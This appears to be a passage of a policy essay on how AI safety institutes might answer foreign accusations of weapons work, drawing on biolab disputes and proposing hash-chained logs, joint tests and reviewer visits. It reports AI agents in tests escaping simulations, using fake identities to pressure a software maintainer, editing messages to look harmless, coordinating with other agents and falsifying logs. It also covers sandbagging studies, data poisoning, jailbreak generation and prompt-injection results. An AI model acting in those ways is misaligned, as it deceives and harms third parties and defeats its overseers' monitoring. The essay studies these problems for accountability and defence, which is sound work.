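The institutes also have to measure abilities that nobody wants a model to have. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* includes tests of whether models can copy themselves online and deceive people. AISI (2026) published two biological studies on 26 October. In one, its researchers tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biological software from limited published information. In the other, they tested whether removing risky data before training keeps an ability out of a protein model that anyone can download. The method worked, but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning (further training on new material). To test this, researchers have to try to restore the missing ability.

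Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave. To study sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, British researchers set up a game with some models that had learned to hide their abilities, and compared ten ways of catching them. AISI also worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to plant harmful documents in training data and see how easily an attacker could corrupt a model.

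In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's defences whatever the request. Of AISI's projects, this is the hardest to defend by comparison with a public-health laboratory. The anthrax in a diagnostic collection occurs naturally, but AISI's researchers made the attack tool themselves, as the CIA did when it copied a Soviet bomblet. Security researchers have long argued that defenders must find such weaknesses before criminals do. They are probably right, but the technique would work equally well for criminals.

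### The Lugar Center's weak points, applied to an institute

Most of the features that made the Lugar Center easy to accuse, such as its secured pathogen collection and its Pentagon funding, have a counterpart at an AI safety institute.

Where a laboratory has germs, an AI safety institute has collections of difficult attack tasks, methods for defeating filters, and access to models that the public cannot use. It keeps much of this secret for good reasons. A leaked set of biology questions might teach someone how to cause harm, and a model that has seen the questions in training will get a falsely high score. NIST says that CAISI used private benchmarks as well as public ones when it evaluated DeepSeek's models. Nobody outside can repeat the private tests, so a Chinese official can say that the Americans wrote them, graded them and kept them secret.

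The two leading institutes belong to civilian ministries rather than defence ministries, which helps them, but both have ties to national security. The British institute, AISI, strengthened its security in 2026 with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. AISI has also written that government testing is valuable because state evaluators can use their special expertise to assess national security risks. The American centre, CAISI, explicitly mentions adversaries in its published tasks. An accuser in Tbilisi had to argue that a health laboratory secretly served a rival government's security policy, whereas CAISI describes work of that kind on its own website.

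Accusers could link an AI safety institute to the activities of its foreign partners and contractors. AISI has agreements with the American, French, German and Australian governments, among others, and with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It has also published cyber research with the security company Irregular. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) reports that in a separate test involving Irregular, a misconfigured environment let an OpenAI model reach the internet and exploit a real website. Nothing suggests that AISI was involved in that test. An article could still mention it alongside AISI's work with Irregular, as articles about Georgia mentioned Bechtel's old chemical sales.

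Even the alarm over tissue samples has a parallel. In September 2025 AISI published a study of people who use chatbots for political information, and in December it published large experiments on how chatbots change people's minds. Both help to show whether AI threatens elections. A hostile newspaper could call them government research into manipulating voters and ask who received the data.

An institute would find it at least as hard as the Lugar Center did to prove that nothing else goes on inside, because a visitor would see only people at computers.

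### Where the comparison fails

As of October 2026, no binding treaty bans AI development. An institute that trained the most dangerous model in the world would break no international limit on training, and no state could file the equivalent of a BWC Article VI complaint. An accuser can charge an institute with hypocrisy, recklessness or espionage, but not with noncompliance. The nearest exception is Article III of the BWC, which forbids members to assist anyone in making biological weapons. An accuser might claim that an institute does so when it restores biological abilities to a model. The claim would be weak, because the testers are not helping anyone to make a weapon, but an accuser could include it in a dossier.

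An AI safety institute also has no strain collection to inspect. Inspectors in Odesa could count tubes and ask why there were so many, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes and delete in seconds. An accuser therefore has no freezer to photograph, and the institute loses a good defence because it cannot show that no copy of a deleted file exists. Large training runs do leave purchase records, electricity bills and logs, because they need thousands of specialised chips for days or weeks.

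The institutes usually test other developers' models. The company that made a model can already run it without filters, so a government test adds little danger. This argument is weaker when an institute changes a model. In 2023, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* listed secure ways to fine-tune systems with sensitive data among the tools the institute might produce.

Finally, the British and American institutes belong to the governments that pay for them. No foreign army built them, so there is less reason to suspect that they serve a foreign power, a suspicion that did much harm in Georgia and Ukraine. It would be more plausible if a richer country paid for an institute in a poorer one.

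### Accusations so far

No state appears to have accused an AI safety institute of developing weapons. Politicians and commentators have instead accused AI safety bodies of political bias, foreign influence, censorship and carelessness.

The charge of bias goes back mainly to CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In NIST's announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the report an evaluation of "American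 vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The Chinese government seems not to have replied publicly to that evaluation, but its statements on related subjects suggest what a reply would say. In February 2025, months before the evaluation, a foreign ministry spokesman answered a question about DeepSeek by opposing ideological lines in technology, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines* (2025). In July 2026 MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, accused Washington of "politicizing and instrumentalising" technology and of punishing Chinese companies on fabricated grounds. It was responding to American threats of sanctions over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. When three American security agencies issued an advisory on distillation that September, the ministry called their claims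 groundless and warned against using them as a pretext, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). None of these statements mentions CAISI, but Beijing could easily make similar accusations against its next report.

China may also have a new forum for such accusations in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), Xi Jinping promised developing countries cooperation through the organization in July 2026 and warned against stretching the idea of national security to put one country's interests above everyone else's.

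The sharpest published attack on the DeepSeek evaluation came from Hartford, a private developer of open models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare, and pointed out that its report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. That is a fair caution to anyone who took Lutnick's remarks to mean spyware. But the findings quoted above are that outsiders can easily hijack the models, which can be true even if nobody sabotaged them. Hartford's criticism therefore weakens Lutnick's summary more than the evaluators' findings. CAISI has also published results favourable to Chinese companies. Its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 reported that the model scored 97 per cent on one mathematics test, above Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 92 per cent, though it was well behind the leading American models in other areas.

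Critics in Washington make the opposite complaint. A former leader of the State Department's AI diplomacy wrote in Just Security that policy experts had scrutinised American models and given China "a free pass". The British institute, AISI, had published only on American systems until 2026. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. AISI had already explained that it concentrates on models likely to match or surpass the best in the world. That accounts for the early years but not for the delay in Washington, which the writer blames on indecision at the Commerce Department.

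In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked the US attorney general to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent because of its contacts with American officials. No public finding against the centre seems to have followed. The centre is not a government institute, and Cruz's question was about lobbying law. But he treated ordinary advice from abroad as covert foreign direction, much as accusers did with the American scientists in Tbilisi.

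When Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025, he said that others had used censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. The British government had tried to pre-empt this complaint four months earlier, when it renamed its own institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute, now called CAISI, measures how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. A government may reasonably want to know that, but the measurement also allows Beijing to call CAISI a political censor, in nearly the words that Lutnick used about its predecessor.

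### The British incident of July 2026

An accuser would find the most useful facts in a report the British institute wrote about itself. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an AI agent had proposed malicious code to a real software project on the public platform GitHub. Within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

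AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in early August, describes 122 runs in which staff set seven models to attack simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent went outside the simulation and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went outside the simulation in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

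In the worst case, the agent looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, which the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. An agent also left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. The institute found no resulting harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

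The institute's explanation is detailed and does it credit. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents did not break out of a sealed system. Staff had also switched off the companies' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. Nobody had instructed the agents either to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The institute conceded that this was only part of the cause, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. It also conceded that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran and had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

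A hostile critic could say that a British government laboratory removed the safety filters from two American models, and that its agents then attacked members of the public under false names and through an anonymity network. All of that is true, but it leaves out the institute's intent. Willison (2026), a software developer and commentator, wrote that the institute "accidentally attacked other companies", and a critic could turn that into an accusation by removing "accidentally".

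The evidence points strongly to an accident. The target was a means of solving a test puzzle, and it is hard to see what a spy would have wanted from it. The institute told GitHub and the people affected, and said it was arranging an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off how powerful the companies' products were. This is also unlikely, since a publicity stunt would hardly dwell on the organiser's own mistakes. The Indian Express quotes Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, as saying that the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly" and that it existed to find such behaviour.

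Two details would still help an accuser. The report says that the incident happened "in a controlled evaluation", which is hard to accept because the agents acted against real people between 25 and 28 July before anyone noticed. The institute also worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind, which an accuser could call destruction of evidence, as Russia did when Ukrainian laboratories killed their cultures in 2022. That charge would be weaker here because GitHub is a separate company and presumably has its own records.

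The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) that it had made the promised changes and could resume most of its work. By then it had reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted the same kind of attack in simulations more often than earlier models did. The simulations put no real person at risk, but a headline could easily accuse the government of building a place for AI to practise attacks.

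### An invented case: the fine-tuning run

Suppose that some years from now a group of states signs an agreement banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. A safety exemption permits a larger run if its purpose is to measure or reduce a danger, if it is no larger than that purpose requires, and if nobody uses the resulting model for anything else. The exemption copies the BWC's test of purpose, type and quantity.

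A national institute wants to know how good a company's model could become at hacking if a hostile state stole it and trained it further. It borrows the model and fine-tunes it on hacking tasks, using 2,000 chips for 20 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the run uses about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly 40 per cent over the limit. A rival government learns of the chip contract and obtains a slide showing that the model became much better at hacking. It publicly accuses the institute of prohibited development, saying it has built a cyberweapon.

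The rival's facts are correct but do little to settle the charge, because a genuine test and a weapons project would both use many chips, produce a more dangerous model and keep it secret. The anthrax in the freezer is ambiguous in the same way. The facts in the table would help to tell a test from a weapons project.

| Fact to establish | Expected if the run was a test | Expected if it was development |
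|---|---|---|
| Plan dated before the run | A question to answer and a point at which to stop | A level of performance to reach for a user |
| Training material | Tasks in the ability being measured | Also work to make the model cheaper, faster or more reliable in use |
| Log of computation | Ends soon after the ability stops rising | Continues after that |
| Use after training | A short period of tests | Steady use for months |
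| Copies of the model | Held by the testers, then deleted | Sent to the company, the armed forces or a spy agency |

The log alone could settle whether the run used more computation than it needed. Suppose it shows that the model's hacking ability stopped rising after 6 × 10²³ operations, but the staff continued to 1.4 × 10²⁴. More than half of the computation then added nothing to the measurement, and without it the run would have stayed under the limit and needed no exemption. The institute would have to explain why the staff continued. If the ability was still rising when the run crossed the limit, stopping there would have given a falsely reassuring result, and the extra computation was part of the measurement.

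The accused institute supplies the log, but outsiders can roughly check it against the electricity bill. If each chip and its cooling draw about 1.5 kilowatts, 2,000 chips use about 1,440 megawatt-hours in 20 days. A bill for several times that much would suggest that the institute used more chips than it declared or ran them for longer.

Both sides would first have to agree on which computation counts toward the limit. If the company had already used 5 × 10²⁵ operations on the original model and the limit covers a model's whole history, an institute would exceed it with an hour of fine-tuning. If only new computation counts, a dishonest developer could split one large run into several small ones. If the agreement allowed both readings, the accuser would choose the first and the accused the second.

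The case is hardest when the institute sends its findings to the company, which uses them to strengthen the model's defences, and a copy of the trained model to the national cyber agency, which says it needs one to prepare the country's networks. Sharing the findings falls within the exemption on any sensible reading, because a measurement is useless if nobody may learn from it. Sharing the model does not, because a cyber agency may attack foreign networks as well as defend its own, and once it has the model the institute can no longer say what the model is for. The agency's good intentions would not clear the institute, since the clause forbids any use other than measuring or reducing the danger, and the rival cannot observe how the agency uses the model.

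Even if the institute sent no copies and deleted the model, it could not prove the deletion. But if it had a dated plan and a log that matched the electricity bill, and there was no trace of later use, a fair judge would find that the exemption covers the run. The judge would reopen the question if a copy turned up.

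## How an AI safety institute can prepare for and answer an accusation

In the invented case of the fine-tuning run, the institute had a defence only because its staff had dated their plan and kept a log before the rival government accused them. The laboratories' best evidence also predated the charges against them. An AI safety institute should do most of its preparation before anyone accuses it, although the work is hardest to fund then.

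### Mandate, control and money

An institute can begin by publishing its purpose, what it does and what it will not do. The list should include the work that looks worst, such as switching off companies' filters, writing jailbreaks and training models to misbehave, because accusers gain most from what officials leave out. The list would also give reviewers something to check their findings against, as Georgia's declaration did for the 2018 visitors.

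An accuser will certainly quote such a list. The institute must also keep the promises in it. If it has promised never to give a trained model to a cyber agency, for example, it must refuse when the agency asks, and much of the measure's value comes from that refusal. The British and American institutes already publish their general purposes and many of their results. A full register would go further by listing every project, even those whose results stay secret.

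Civilian control protects the British and American institutes from the suspicion that Pentagon money brought on the Lugar Center, but they are not fully separate from the intelligence agencies. In October 2025 the British institute took on Adam Beaumont, a former AI chief at GCHQ, as its interim director, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. People who understand how states attack networks often come from such agencies, so a complete ban on hiring from them would make the institutes' tests worse. The institutes could protect themselves with less harm to their work by publishing how many staff are on loan from military or intelligence bodies and what those staff are allowed to take back with them.

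An institute should publish a yearly table of its foreign funding in one currency. Such a table would have prevented the confusion over American support for the Lugar Center. It should also include donations other than money. METR, for example, takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it discloses that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the use of their models. The table would take little staff time, though some donors may dislike appearing in it.

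Written terms matter most where a richer country pays for an institute in a poorer one. The terms should include a narrow secrecy clause, which Ukraine's 2005 agreement lacked. They should also say who may hold copies of a trained model and when the holders must delete them, and let the host government publish results without the donor's consent. Such terms for a foreign-funded institute are still only an idea, and the nearest examples so far are agreements between partners. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that the American institute signed memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and had another with its British counterpart.

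### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

An accused institute will want to show its test records, and the accuser will reply that staff wrote them only recently. A hash function removes most of that doubt. It turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the file.

Suppose a model solves 41, 58 and 63 per cent of a set of hacking tasks on three successive tests. A toy hash function, simple enough to work out by hand, multiplies the first score by 31, adds the second, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. It then repeats these steps with that remainder and the third score.

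- 41 × 31 + 58 = 1,329, which leaves 332.
- 332 × 31 + 63 = 10,355, which leaves 385.

The institute publishes 385 that day and keeps the scores private. A year later a rival government claims that staff doctored the results. The institute shows the log to a reviewer whom both sides accept, and the reviewer repeats the calculation and gets 385. If someone had lowered the middle score to 48, the reviewer would have got 75.

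The toy function is easy to cheat because it has only 997 possible results. A forger who wrote 41, 57 and 94 would also get 385. A real function such as SHA-256, a public American standard, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody has yet found two files that give the same result.

A hash can reveal the contents of a short log. An outsider who knew that the file held three whole-number percentages could hash all 1,030,301 combinations on a laptop and see which one matched. Staff can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and showing that number only to the reviewer.

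A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the log since the institute published the hash, but not that the log was complete or truthful when staff wrote it. They could have left out a run, or published hashes of two different logs and later shown the more favorable one. To make this harder, the institute can publish exactly one hash every day, including days without tests, and put the previous day's hash into each new file. Removing a day would then break the chain. Partner institutes should keep copies of the hashes so that the institute cannot edit its own list undetected.

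If the Ukrainian laboratories in Kharkiv and Poltava had published hashes of their inventories before the invasion, Kyiv could have shown the inventories to a neutral expert after staff destroyed the samples, and proved that they dated from before the invasion. The expert would still have had to check whether the inventories were complete.

The systems an AI institute tests may also interfere with its records. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. That October, METR argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as critical security systems. For an institute, this means hashing the log every few minutes on a machine the agents cannot reach, because an agent would have all day to rewrite a log that is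 hashed only at midnight.

Software publishers have long used hashes to let people check downloads, so the technique is proven and inexpensive. It seems that no AI institute has yet used it to answer a foreign accuser, though this has been proposed.

Hashes cannot reveal a run that staff never logged, but a monitoring device that the institute did not control could register one, which would give a judge better evidence than an electricity bill. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Much of this equipment still has to be built or tested against serious attempts to defeat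 it, and governments have no agreement for it to verify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. For now, an institute will have to rely on its invoices, its electricity bills and the testimony of its staff.

### Joint tests and the terms of a visit

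If several countries run a test together, each government has its own results and can use them to contradict a false account of the test. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and passed its results to the American one, and the international network has run joint exercises since. But the partners have mostly been friendly governments, and British support for an American test of a Chinese model will not persuade the Chinese government.

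An institute could widen the group, as Georgia did for its 2018 visit. It could ask Malaysia or Brazil to write its own tasks and run them on the same model. If the partners exchanged only scores, they could not check one another's tasks, but exchanging the tasks would risk leaking attack methods.

An institute needs rules for visits before a dispute begins. Georgia and Russia were still arguing over the terms of a visit in 2020, years after the accusation was first made, and they never agreed. AI companies have been testing such terms on themselves since the summer of 2026, and an institute can learn from the results.

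After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. A reviewer given a complete log and a week to read it may therefore miss most of its contents. Visit rules should base the length of a visit on the volume of records and let reviewers choose which days to examine closely.

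That September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator, according to WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

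Anthropic announced its terms for the outside evaluator METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

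OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms of the agreement with Apollo. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

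Critics found these terms much weaker than Altman's promise. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an employee not on an approved list cannot have a substantive conversation with Apollo before OpenAI knows about it, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to meet other staff.

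An institute writing its own visit rules could copy Anthropic's short list of exclusions and reviewers' right to dispute redactions. It should not copy how either company selects reviewers, since both choose their own. Georgia did better in 2018, when it invited every member of the BWC to send experts.

### When the accusation comes

A rival government may raise its suspicion privately first, so it needs someone to contact. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) describe the channel in similar terms, except that the fact sheet uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

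The channel would suit a case like the British institute's accident in July. If an agent from an American test got into a Chinese network, the Americans could quickly call to explain that nobody had ordered an attack and tell Chinese engineers what to look for. The channel would suit a charge of forbidden training less well, because that is a dispute about compliance. Even so, asking privately first, as Cuba did in 1996, gives the accused time to find the right documents.

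The two governments have not publicly settled how the channel will work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents, and that both would have to agree on a threshold for telling the other. He suggested that technical staff could work through the existing safety institutes. This would put an institute's experts in contact with their counterparts before a crisis, but another office should handle questions about any accident that the institute itself caused.

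Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. American officials emphasised the resulting understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. It did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two leaders expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Even an established channel may fail when it is most needed. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after then House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and that contacts remained limited after the two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023. An institute should keep a dated copy of every question and answer so that it can rebut any claim, like the one Russia made about Georgia, that a request went unanswered.

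Once the charge is public, the institute's first statement should confirm whatever is true in it. For the fine-tuning run, the institute would confirm the chip contract and the model's improvement at hacking. It would then explain why it did the work, point to the hash published before the run began, and name the people who may examine the plan and the log. Some newspapers would print only the admission, but the accuser already has these facts, and silence would repeat Georgia's mistake over the US Army unit. The British institute was candid in its report on the July accident, which gave hostile readers plenty to quote but also made the suspicion of a deliberate attack hard to sustain.

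An institute should have its supporting papers cleared for release before an accusation comes, because lawyers, security officials and the company that owns the model all have to agree. Outside biologists assessed the Ukrainian documents within about a week in March 2022, and an institute that needs a month to clear a test plan will release it after public attention has passed. Companies and institutes have some practice agreeing on what to publish. For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which acts online for its user, and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. Clearing papers in advance takes staff time and may produce documents that nobody ever uses.

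The institute should then invite reviewers whom countries friendly to the accuser trust. METR is the obvious choice in London or Washington, and the British institute turned to it after the July accident. But METR lists that institute among its partners and belongs to a consortium run by the American one, so Chinese officials could fairly object that it is not neutral. A team could pair METR with experts from countries that took no side over the Ukrainian laboratories, such as Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa, and include someone from a state that supports the accuser. That person might dissent or pass information to their government. If any dissent has to be in writing and cite a particular record, other governments can check it.

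One spokesperson should answer for the institute, its ministry and any foreign partner. That would avoid inconsistencies such as the conflicting dates for the handover of the Lugar Center. Responses would be slower, because the spokesperson has to check facts with several offices. The rule should apply only to public statements, so that staff remain free to speak to reviewers.

### Correcting the record and repairing faults

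An institute will get something wrong in its first reply, and it should publish a dated correction on the same page as that reply. Georgian officials were still disowning a reported remark about a Russian inspection seven years later. The British institute could usefully withdraw its phrase "a controlled evaluation".

The review will probably also find faults unrelated to the charge. If the Odesa institute had checked its inherited strains after the 2018 inspection and published the result, Ukraine could have answered Russia with a newer document.

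AI organisations have begun to publish their own failures. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, but said it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The British institute's pause after the July accident delayed research that governments wanted, but if it had continued and had a second accident, it would have looked indifferent.

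### What openness can cost, and what protection can hide

Some test results are dangerous to publish. The method behind the ChatGPT Agent attack would have helped criminals before OpenAI repaired the product, and a biological test may never be safe to release. Publishing a hash partly solves this problem, because it commits the institute to a result without revealing it. Reviewers still have to see the result, and the public has to trust the reviewers. METR tries to tell readers where its conclusions depend on evidence they cannot see. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which drew on access to the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that METR had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. An institute could make a similar statement in its own reports.

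A visitor could also use a review to spy. A visitor to the Lugar Center could learn where the freezers were, but a visitor to an AI institute might leave with a copy of the model. The host can require reviewers to work on its computers, forbid storage devices and record every file they open. Anthropic's exclusion of model design is also a reasonable precaution, but it leaves reviewers with less evidence. A person familiar with earlier reviews told Reuters that information companies regard as vital intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. If an institute withholds the design, its reviewers should say which questions they could not answer as a result.

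These measures will not satisfy a determined accuser, as Georgia and Ukraine found with Russia. They are meant for undecided governments. An institute can limit the work by answering each charge once in full and then referring to that answer.

The most serious objection to strong protection is that it could shelter a real violator. An institute with a respectable mandate, a safety exemption and a friendly review on file would be a good place to hide a weapons project, as some Soviet disease stations were. The table shows how a guilty institute might evade each measure, and how far anyone had tried that measure for AI by early December 2026.

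| Measure | Tried for AI? | How a guilty institute could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Published mandate | Yes, in general terms | Leave the forbidden project out |
| Open account of funding | By METR, a private body | Take payment through a contractor |
| Published hashes of test logs | Apparently not | Never log the run |
| Joint tests | Yes, mostly among friendly states | Test one model jointly and train another alone |
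| Resident outside reviewers | Yes, at companies | Choose the reviewers and the staff they meet |
| Monitors on chips | Apparently not | Use undeclared chips |
| US-China incident channel | Agreed, details unsettled | Report an accident and hide the programme |

Each measure is easy to evade alone, but evading several together is harder because the false accounts have to agree. A run that staff leave out of the log still needs chips, electricity and people, and the reviewers can ask the supplier, the power company and the employees about it.

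People are the most important source of evidence here. The pathologists who kept autopsy tissue in Sverdlovsk probably revealed more than any arranged visit could have. An institute should therefore give its staff a protected way to speak to outside reviewers without telling their managers, and the reviewers should be able to use what they hear. This would cause an innocent institute some embarrassment and perhaps lead to a few malicious reports.

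In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way the dismissals may make colleagues afraid to speak to evaluators. An institute could reduce that fear among its own staff by letting someone outside its management decide whether a disclosure to a reviewer broke the rules.
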